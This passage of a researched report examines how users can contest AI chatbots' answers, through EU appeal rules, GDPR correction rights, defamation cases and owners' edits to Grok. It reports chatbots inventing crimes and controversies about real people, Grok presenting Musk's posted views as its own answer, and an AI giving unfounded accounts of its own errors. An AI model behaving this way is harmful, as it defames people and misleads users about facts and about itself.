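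Reputation may work better for choosing who makes rulings than for choosing who can dispute them. Nechepurenko notes that a newer version of UMA's system can restrict who proposes an outcome, and *SoK* describes an arrangement in which only approved people can propose outcomes but anyone can challenge them. Approved proposers have a record to protect, and outsiders can still object when a proposal is wrong.

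Requiring challengers to have a reputation would exclude many of the people with the most to lose. Charlie Savage came to Grokipedia because it had invented controversies about him. Under a rule like the one X applies to raters, he would have had to wait six months before he could object.

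## Platform appeals and outside dispute bodies

Polymarket asks people to put up $750 before they can dispute a ruling. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, makes social media companies pay for disputes instead. People in the EU can use it to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, leave one up or suspend an account. Few of these disputes depend on a question of fact, but they are a large working example of appeals that a company doesn't fully control.

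### Four steps, from notice to court

The Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, sets out these steps:

1. **Notice with reasons (Article 17).** A company that removes or demotes a user's post, cuts off payments or suspends an account must tell the user what it did and why. The notice has to give the facts the company relied on, the law or rule the post broke, any use of automation and the ways to appeal.
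2. **Internal complaint (Article 20).** For at least six months, the user can complain to the platform free of charge. So can someone who reported a post as illegal and saw the platform leave it up. The platform must reply with a reasoned decision.
3. **Outside body (Article 21).** The user can take the dispute to any organisation that a national regulator has certified for that kind of case.
4. **Court.** The user can sue at any stage.

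Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms can't make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". A platform under this rule could not leave complaints to an AI alone, as Grokipedia does with Grok. But the Act doesn't specify how closely a person must review each decision, so a company might argue that a quick glance at the software's recommendation is enough.

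An outside body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to repay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven outside bodies now handle these disputes and that, in practice, the platform pays the fees no matter who wins. It argues that a fee structure meant to raise quality now encourages bodies to take more cases. A body that earns a fee from each case has a reason to attract more, and users will presumably prefer one that often sides with them.

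The biggest weakness is that the outside body's decision isn't binding. The platform has to engage with the body "in good faith", but it can refuse to follow the decision.

### Who wins, and by default

Platforms handle most appeals themselves. Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the Act took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

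That number has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Its reviewers ask the platform for the disputed post, or for the last post that led to a suspension. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can make a *default decision* in the user's favour without judging the case.

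Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives this breakdown of its decisions:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 9,092 of these 10,285 decisions, or 88%, but 81% of their wins were defaults. When the reviewers could see the content, users won 59% of the time.

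Most of the defaults involve account suspensions. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but the platforms sent enough material for it to decide fewer than 150 on their merits. It sided with the user in only 35% of those. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the content. In other cases they sent only the text of the user's profile, which was of little use.

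In the newer figures, reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 74% of them, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Without the scam cases, the rate would still be about 71%.

Other bodies have the same trouble getting material. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a Berlin body where Eder and Russo work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025. But of the cases where it expected the platform to send the restricted post, it had to decide 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favor.

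### Whether the platform obeys

Winning by default may achieve very little. Appeals Centre Europe says it still doesn't get consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. It had sent them more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three civil society groups that report hate speech, and it knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. The platforms had rejected the rest or not replied.

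User Rights does track the outcomes of its cases. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so in about 13%. Those figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

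Under the same law and with the same reviewers, a TikTok user was about ten times as likely as a Meta user to get a result. Differences in the complaints could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

The campaign group HateAid (2025) tried reports, internal complaints and outside bodies between April 2024 and July 2025, and found "serious deficiencies". The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study for the European Commission, was more positive, concluding that the out-of-court system works but is still developing. It lists five problem areas, including the exchange of case information, fees and the implementation of decisions.

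Meta created and funded the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, and has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts, though it can reject the Board's broader policy recommendations. The Board chooses its own cases and publishes only a few dozen decisions a year, out of what have been hundreds of thousands of appeals.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board. The Act requires certified bodies to be financially independent of platforms, and the Centre often rules against Meta. Still, people who lose a case against Meta may want to know about the grant.

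### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The 74% overturn rate covers only the decisions that people appealed, and people with good cases are more likely to appeal. The rate is therefore not evidence that platforms get three-quarters of all their decisions wrong.

Suppose a platform makes one million decisions and 2% are wrong. Suppose also that 5% of the people it treated wrongly appeal, compared with 0.03% of those it treated correctly.

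| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Share appealed | 5% | 0.03% |
| Appeals | 1,000 | 294 |

If the reviewers never make a mistake, 1,000 of the 1,294 appeals succeed. The overturn rate is then 77%, although 98% of the original decisions were right.

Now suppose people with bad cases become ten times as willing to appeal, perhaps because of an organised campaign. The number of unfounded appeals rises to 2,940 and the overturn rate drops to 25%, even though the quality of the platform's decisions hasn't changed.

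In both versions, 19,000 of the 20,000 people with a wrong decision never appeal, so 95% of the errors would remain even if the appeal system decided every appeal correctly.

To find the error rate, someone has to check a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody disputed. In this example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors and usually put the error rate between 1% and 3%. The same applies to an AI company that publishes how many complaints about its assistant's answers it accepted, because a low number could mean accurate answers, a reviewer hostile to complaints, or many unfounded complaints.

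The Oversight Board's rate is even harder to interpret because the Board looks for difficult and important cases. Default decisions add another distortion because they depend on whether the platform sent the file.

### Disputes about facts

Users do worse when the dispute is over misinformation. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 310 platform decisions to leave up posts reported as misinformation, and overturned 96 (31%). For hate speech the figure was 70%. It also reviewed 12 removals for misinformation and upheld them all.

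These numbers don't mean that platforms are good at judging facts. People may report many posts simply because they disagree with them. The Centre also decides whether a platform followed its own policies, not whether a post is true, so its reviewers can agree that a false claim should stay up if the platform's rules allow it.

One case from March 2026 involved a TikTok video of a newsreader talking about Russian missile launches at Ukraine. Someone had added an artificial voice and used AI to match the presenter's lips to it. The Centre found that the fake voice and editing broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. By mid-April, TikTok had not acted on the decision, and the video was still online.

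The closest earlier example of an appeal over a fact comes from Meta's professional fact-checking programme. From December 2016, Meta paid outside organisations to rate posts with labels such as "False", "Partly False" and "Missing Context". It attached warnings to posts rated false and showed them to fewer people, and it placed further limits on publishers that repeatedly shared such posts.

A publisher had two ways to get a rating changed. It could correct the article, say so clearly on the page and ask the fact-checker to look again, or it could write to the fact-checker and explain why the rating was wrong. If the fact-checker agreed, Meta lifted the penalty. Meta did not normally review ratings, so the fact-checker that had issued the rating also decided the appeal.

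That arrangement gave the publisher a named person to argue with and a written article to answer, which is more than most people get from an AI company. But the publisher still had no independent review. In late 2021, the medical journal *The BMJ* published an investigation into a contractor that had worked on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Lead Stories, which later checked the Boston footage, labeled the investigation "Missing Context" and refused the journal's request to change the label.

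*The BMJ*'s editors then complained in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the fact-check had not identified anything false in the article. Lead Stories was worried about what readers would conclude from the article, and stood by the label. The dispute was largely about framing, as were many of the crowd notes that Wack and Warren examined, and a second reviewer might not have settled it either, but could at least have said which parts of the article were in dispute.

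Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025 and moved to crowd notes there, while keeping fact-checkers in other countries at the time. No single author or editor can withdraw a note on appeal, so an American publisher that objects to one has to hope that enough contributors rate it unhelpful.

Publishers in the EU may have a new way to dispute the effects of a bad fact-check rating. Since March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about warning screens and demoted posts, which typically follow such a rating. It would presumably ask whether Meta had applied its policy correctly, and might never consider whether the fact-checker was right.

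### What a reviewer would need for an AI answer

A moderation dispute usually starts with a post that stays the same, an author and a written rule. An AI answer often lacks all three, and each absence causes a different problem.

Because an assistant's answers vary, the reviewer would need a saved copy of the disputed answer, the details that belong in a good error report, and the pages the assistant had read. The user can supply some of this with a screenshot or a shared link, but only the company can reliably supply the rest. Platforms have often failed to send reviewers even the single post in dispute.

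When someone wins a moderation appeal, the company restores their post or account and the case is over. A dispute over an AI's answer involves no user's post to restore, so after someone wins, the company still has to make a correction and check that it worked.

The lack of a specific rule may be the hardest gap to fill in appeals against AI answers. A moderator can compare a photograph with a policy on nudity, but an AI company's general promise to be accurate doesn't set how much evidence an assistant needs before it calls a claim false, or when it should call the claim "unproven" instead. A reviewer would need a standard, such as whether the evidence available when the assistant answered supported the answer at the level of confidence it was given.

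Default decisions would work badly here. If Meta sends no evidence for a suspension, restoring the user's account is reasonable. But suppose an assistant correctly dated the Boston footage to 2025 and someone disputed the date. If the company missed the deadline and the complainant won by default, the assistant might have to tell people that the footage was old. Marking the date as "disputed" would be less harmful but still wrong.

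The Centre's own procedure offers a better model. When a platform doesn't send a post that it has left up, reviewers may decide the case using the link from the user. This method suits disputes about facts because the important evidence is often public. A reviewer could date the Boston footage from local television recordings without xAI's help. The company's records would mainly help explain why Grok got it wrong.

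Grok's public replies on X are an easier case than private chats because each one is a fixed post from a named account, and X has rules for posts. But the Act's complaint rights mostly concern content that users provide. Grok's replies come from the company that runs the platform, so it is unclear how far those rights would cover them.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) calls it a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as chat. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with the designation. ChatGPT was still designated in October, according to Peers's summary of the law,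 *Digital Services Act* (2026).

ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many people use ChatGPT without searching the web and that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of the chat function if that function counts as a system related to the search engine.

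Neither reading gives users a right to appeal an answer. Articles 20 and 21 apply to "online platforms", which let people share content with the public, and the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine instead. OpenAI's new duties include assessing and reducing risks, paying for independent audits, publishing reports and giving researchers access to data, but not handling complaints about answers. The two articles also don't cover AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, because the Act treats Google Search as a search engine too.

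*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the platform label comes with a "safe harbour", a shield against liability. If the EU had called ChatGPT a platform, users might have gained a complaint system for some decisions, but OpenAI might also have gained a defence against lawsuits.

Users would probably still have had no appeal against a wrong answer. Article 20 lists the decisions that users can challenge, such as removing a post, suspending an account or stopping payments. A factual error by ChatGPT, such as a wrong date, isn't on the list. Lawmakers would have to create a right to appeal such errors, or OpenAI would have to offer one voluntarily.

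Researchers' access to data could be more useful for now. From January, outside researchers can ask OpenAI for data to study risks to elections and public debate, among other things. If they get a representative sample of answers, they could estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong, including in answers nobody complained about.

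## Legal claims over false statements

The Digital Services Act gives nobody a right to appeal a chatbot's wrong answer, but older laws let some people demand a correction or compensation. These laws mostly protect the person or company the answer describes. If a user asks about the Boston video and gets the wrong date, the error alone doesn't give them a legal claim. MSNBC might have one, since the false date implied that the channel had deceived its viewers.

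Data protection law covers inaccurate information about a living person, even if it is harmless or flattering. Defamation law covers false statements that damage the reputation of a person or company. A wrong birth date can therefore break data protection law, but it is rarely defamatory.

### The right to a correction

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle information about identifiable people to keep it accurate. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay, "having regard to the purposes" for which they use the data. Article 16 lets the person concerned demand a correction, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, the person can complain to a national regulator for free or go to court.

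Article 19 of the GDPR goes further than most channels for disputing an AI's answer, because a company that corrects someone's personal data must also tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

AI companies could use the reference to "purposes" as a defence, arguing that a chatbot's purpose is to produce plausible text, not to keep records about people. But companies also promote chatbots as a way to find things out, and users rely on them for facts. In May 2024 a taskforce of European regulators took the preliminary view that warning users about errors is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

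The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statements about people. The first, in April 2024, was for a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed he was that person. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* reports that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it couldn't correct data. OpenAI offered to block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would have hidden all other information about him too.

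Blocking a person's name can hide accurate information about other people who share it. Changing a fact stored in a model can make the model get other facts wrong, but a company can instead have the assistant look up a fact such as a date.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025). OpenAI sent him a standard reply when he complained.

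Newer versions of ChatGPT search the web, and noyb accepts that this may make the story less likely to reappear. The group asked the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a fine, and for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data, with notice to everyone who had received the false answer.

### What regulators have decided

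Neither complaint is known to have produced a decision. noyb still listed Holmen's as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it. The birth-date complaint was still open in December 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Both ended up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. noyb had tried to avoid this in Holmen's case by complaining only about the American company, arguing that the Dublin office had no real say over the model.

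Ireland's Data Protection Commission has settled at least one complaint about ChatGPT, though it concerned access to data, not a false answer. The commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a person who asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index linking its training data to particular people. It could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but did not find this person's. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training.

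The person told OpenAI in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied. After OpenAI replied again, the regulator asked whether the person accepted the outcome, got no answer and treated the case as resolved. The complaint took 19 months. A promise about future training does not change what a current model states.

In 2023 Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT and told OpenAI to let people have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. In late 2024 it fined the company €15 million, mainly over its legal basis for using personal data, its openness about that use, a data breach and age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026.

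That had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It also notes that the ban quickly led OpenAI to publish a privacy notice and let people opt out of training. Regulators have therefore changed OpenAI's practices through pressure, but have not established what the accuracy principle requires of a chatbot.

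Lawyers disagree about whether the accuracy principle applies to invented statements. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether a made-up statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented Holmen's supposed crimes as fact, so his case should be among the easier ones. The observations on AI in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) cover transparency, children and the right to object, among other subjects, but have no separate heading for accuracy.

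In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. As published, the proposal would make it easier to train AI on personal data and let companies refuse access requests made for purposes unrelated to data protection. It would leave the accuracy principle and Article 16 unchanged. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, but probably not enough to exclude a false answer that gives someone's full name.

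### Publication, fault and harm

Defamation law developed to deal with statements people made about others. In the United States, claimants generally have to show that the defendant was at fault and that a false and damaging statement about them reached another person and caused harm. Each of these is harder to prove when an AI generated the statement.

*Publication* means that someone other than the claimant received the statement. This is easy to show for a newspaper, but a chatbot gives most of its answers in private. Holmen typed his question himself, so an American court would want evidence that someone else had seen the answer, which the GDPR does not require.

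The fault a claimant has to prove depends on who the claimant is. A private person or company usually has to show negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A language model has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the claimant has to prove what people at the defendant company knew.

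*Harm* can be lost business, a damaged reputation or, in some states, emotional distress. Many people never find out who saw a chatbot's answer about them or who acted on it.

A law known as Section 230 protects American internet companies from legal claims over what others post on their services. But *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) explains that it doesn't protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. This exception probably covers the company behind a chatbot.

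### The American cases

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. The journalist soon realised this was untrue and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Walters lost to OpenAI on every point. The court found that the journalist had not believed the answer, and that a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings would not have taken it as fact. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it promoted ChatGPT for research while knowing ChatGPT could make things up. The court required evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer was probably false, and Walters had none. He had also suffered no loss. Under Georgia law, he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked for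 a correction.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has stronger evidence of harm. Customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 and told the company they had read in Google's results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. If a court treats Wolf River as a private company, it will have to prove only negligence.

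Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that Google tried to move the case to federal court, which large companies generally prefer, but a judge ruled in January 2026 that it had asked too late. The ruling came ten months after Wolf River served its complaint and did not address whether Google was liable.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies. In one suit, he claimed that Meta's assistant had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise it on political bias in its AI. Because they settled, the court made no ruling that other claimants could rely on.

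Starbuck's case against Google lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including claims that he had sexually assaulted a minor and shot a man in the leg. Google told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone they misled, according to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*. Google did not argue that the statements were true.

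In July 2026 Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She did not decide whether Google had defamed Starbuck, because at this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. The *Walters* ruling came after both sides had gathered evidence, so the two rulings don't conflict.

The court may later reject some of Starbuck's evidence. He says that Google's AI generated admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disliked. Adams accepted both for now because nobody had yet established what information the AI can access about itself. But as Erdal pointed out, a chatbot's account of its own errors is poor evidence. Google's logs would be a much more reliable record of who received the statements.

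### German courts and AI summaries

German courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible, partly because claimants there asked for a ban on the statements instead of money. A German court can ban a false statement without finding anyone at fault.

In September 2025 a Hamburg court temporarily barred xAI from spreading Grok's false claim that taxpayers fund Campact, a campaigning association, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court could hear a case against an American company because the post was in German, aimed at German users and about a German association.

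The fullest ruling so far concerns Google's AI Overviews. In January 2026, people who searched for a German publisher's name with the word "scam", which Google's search box suggested, read in the AI Overview that the publisher was known for dishonest business practices. The overview linked the publisher to companies it had nothing to do with, and the first source cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

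Google argued that it was only showing what was on other websites. Munich Regional Court I (2026) disagreed in May, holding that the summaries were Google's own statements. The AI had reworded and restructured the material and added claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, so the publisher had nobody but Google to sue over them. For the same reasons, Google could not use the protection that the Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's content.

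Google also argued that people know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court replied that a statement isn't excused because readers can check it, and compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, which many people read without the article. It added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every source. The Georgia court gave the warnings in *Walters* far more weight, but the reader in that case was a journalist who did check.

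Google planned to appeal, according to Security Management (2026), so higher courts may take a different view.

### What changes once the company knows

Telling an AI company about an error can greatly strengthen a claim against it, because its AI may repeat a false statement long after someone has objected. Walters couldn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the error in his case, whereas Starbuck says he told Google repeatedly about the errors in his.

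He first complained on X in December 2023, tagging Google's chief executive. An employee contacted him the same day, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department then received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came after the second letter.

Adams found it possible that the letters had listed the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them but did nothing. That would be evidence of actual malice, but the court has not seen the letters. If the letters were about other statements, they would be weaker evidence, because someone can know that an AI has made one false claim about a person without knowing that its next claim is false. Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

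In the Munich case, the publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February the summary was still much the same, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

According to Munich Regional Court I, a company's duty to check an AI summary might begin only when someone complains. But once Google had been told, it could have compared the summary with the linked pages. German law limits this duty to obvious errors for ordinary search results. The court refused to apply that limit to the AI summary because Google could check it without contacting anyone else.

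A notice needs the same details as a good error report, along with evidence that the answer is false. The sender should send it both by letter and through the company's own form, and keep a copy. The notice can also serve as a request under Article 16 of the GDPR.

### When the user is the one misled

Users have the best chance of winning a claim when a business's chatbot gives them wrong information about the business itself. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly answered that customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

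In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of the airline's website against another. The Munich court used much the same reasoning two years later.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, and it would be harder to apply to a general assistant. Air Canada was describing its own fares to a customer, and Moffatt could show an exact loss. Someone who acts on a chatbot's mistaken account of the news has no such relationship with the company that runs it, and the company's terms usually warn that answers may be wrong.

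Users can also complain to a consumer regulator. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153 of them to the news site Gizmodo. Many were about cancelling a subscription or about limits on use, and others objected to Grok's refusal to produce certain material (Novak, 2026, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*).

A few did involve factual rulings. Some people had asked Grok whether a person who contacted them was a scammer, and a wrong answer could be financially disastrous. Another user accused xAI of advertising a settings feature that didn't work, and cited Grok's admission as evidence. That evidence is as weak as the admissions in Starbuck's case.

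Novak could not verify the complaints, and the released ones may not be typical. Still, they suggest that people complain to the FTC mainly about money and access, and seldom to get a fact corrected. The FTC wouldn't be much help with corrections because it doesn't decide individual disputes. It looks for patterns in complaints and can take a company to court.

### What a win delivers

| Dispute | Time from first complaint | Result so far |
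|---|---|---|
| Publisher against Google, Munich | Under 4 months | A ban on listed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | About 15 months | C$812 |
| Access complaint about OpenAI, Ireland | 19 months | A copy of the person's data and a filter on future training |
| Holmen's complaint about OpenAI | 20 months and continuing | No known decision |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | 31 months to the July 2026 ruling | Permission to continue |

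(Holmen's time runs from noyb's complaint to the regulator.)

None of these results requires an AI to give a correct answer. The Munich ban forbids certain statements, and Google could obey it by showing no summary. The summary had improved before the judgment and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google attributed the change to an automatic update. The court imposed the ban anyway, because the summaries kept varying and Google had not made a binding promise to stop.

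Suing for damages makes sense only when the losses are large. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers. If a case costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of success, the damages would have to exceed about $333,000 for the suit to be worthwhile. Wolf River says it lost far more than that. A plumber who lost two customers couldn't afford to sue, even with conclusive evidence that the AI was wrong.

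Under the GDPR people can complain for free, and a group such as noyb can act for them. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board overruled a Belgian regulator that had dismissed a complaint about cookies because noyb was driving it, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026). The decision makes it harder for regulators to dismiss such complaints, but it doesn't make them decide faster.

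### The danger to true statements

In principle the law protects true statements, even harmful ones. Munich Regional Court I has noted that people and companies generally have to put up with them. But the outcome of a case often depends on what each side has to prove.

The Munich court put the burden of proof on Google for several damaging claims, including that the publisher ignored written enquiries and kept asking customers to pay after they had already paid. Google pointed to bad reviews, some from customers who said they had paid for subscriptions and not received them. The court decided that reviews by unknown people were not enough, so it treated the claims as untrue, although nobody had proved them false.

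The rule that a company must have evidence before its AI accuses someone would have helped Charlie Savage, who had to persuade Grok that invented events had never happened. But it would also help a dishonest trader whose victims had complained only in anonymous reviews. Answering that "some reviewers report unanswered letters" would be closer to the evidence than either accusing the trader or saying nothing.

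Disputes that never reach a court are a bigger danger, because they can lead an AI company to block true statements. A sentence about a local builder earns the company almost nothing, while defending it could cost thousands. If the builder's lawyer writes to complain, the cheapest response is to block the sentence, even if the company is almost certain it is true. Blocking the builder's name is easier still. Users would not know anything was missing, and a customer who could have confirmed the sentence would never hear about the complaint.

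A newspaper may defend an article because its reporter spent months on it and its reputation depends on it, but an AI company has no such reasons to defend one answer among billions. Rich claimants can exploit this far more easily than poor ones, because they can send many letters and credibly threaten to sue.

Abolishing legal claims would protect true statements from removal, but people like Holmen would have to rely on the company's goodwill, and he got a standard reply. Readers lose little if a company deletes only the accusation it can't support, but blocking a person's name also removes every true statement about that person. Courts and regulators could reduce this harm by ordering the narrowest change that deals with the falsehood and requiring companies to record what they removed and at whose request.

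## When the owner or a government wants the answer changed

A builder's lawyer can make it expensive for an AI company to keep a true sentence in an answer, but the company still decides whether to delete it. The company's owner can change an answer without persuading anyone. A government can put pressure on the company or run its own chatbot.

Owners and governments have several powers that ordinary users lack:

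- An owner can have the system prompt rewritten, which is quick and affects every conversation.
- An owner can also choose which sources the assistant trusts, or retrain the model.
- A government can edit the official web pages that an assistant relies on.
- A government can set conditions for buying AI, and cancel the contract of a company that breaks them.
- Officials can threaten an investigation. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over chatbots that had allegedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A ranking like that is an opinion, so there was no factual error to correct.

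Owners need some power to change their AI's answers. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI told it to be "politically incorrect", and the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. It shouldn't have had to wait for an appeal before doing so. Courts may also hold a company responsible for what its AI writes, as the Munich court did with Google, and a company can't take that responsibility unless it can change the answers.

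### Musk's complaints about Grok

*The New York Times* tested how xAI's instructions had changed Grok's political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper's reporters asked Grok 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, with system prompts that xAI had written at different times. This helps to separate the effect of the prompts from that of retraining.

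By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the newspaper's findings quoted by FlowingData (2025). The prompts clearly changed the answers, but imprecisely.

Some of the changes followed complaints by Musk. In June 2025 Grok wrote that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the prompt xAI was using by 6 July, Grok's answer to the *Times* was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The two answers leave opposite impressions, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since one is about deaths and the other about incidents.

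When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Both answers were opinions that no evidence could prove wrong, so the change did not correct a factual error.

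xAI also changed how Grok treated its sources. In July 2025 it told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased, Fortune (2025) reported. That is reasonable advice if Grok applies it to every outlet and still checks the claim. But an instruction to distrust a whole class of sources can change thousands of factual rulings without anyone showing that a single one was wrong.

Grok can adopt Musk's views without an order from him. When the news agency AFP asked Grok 4 whether people should colonise Mars, the model first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject and then gave his opinion as its main answer, according to SpaceDaily. The Australian researcher Jeremy Howard saw Grok do the same with a question about Israel and Palestine. Both were questions of opinion, but an assistant that looks up its owner's views on such questions might also do so when a question of fact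 is politically sensitive.

The *Times* analysis used questions from a survey of political ideology, so a move to the right was not necessarily a move away from the truth. The Decoder notes that a business version of Grok without the extra instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Musk could reply that all three have the same left-wing bias because they were trained on similar text. To support that, he would need to show which of their factual answers were wrong.

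xAI does deserve credit for publishing Grok's system prompts. It began doing so in May 2025, after an employee had, without permission, added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa and Grok repeated the idea in public. Published prompts let outsiders see what xAI changed and when.

### Musk's complaint about Community Notes

In February 2025 President Trump said that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had an approval rating of 4%. Crowd notes on X cited a Ukrainian poll that put it at 57%. Musk then said that governments and the traditional media were increasingly gaming Community Notes and that he was working on a fix. He also said that Zelensky controlled the poll.

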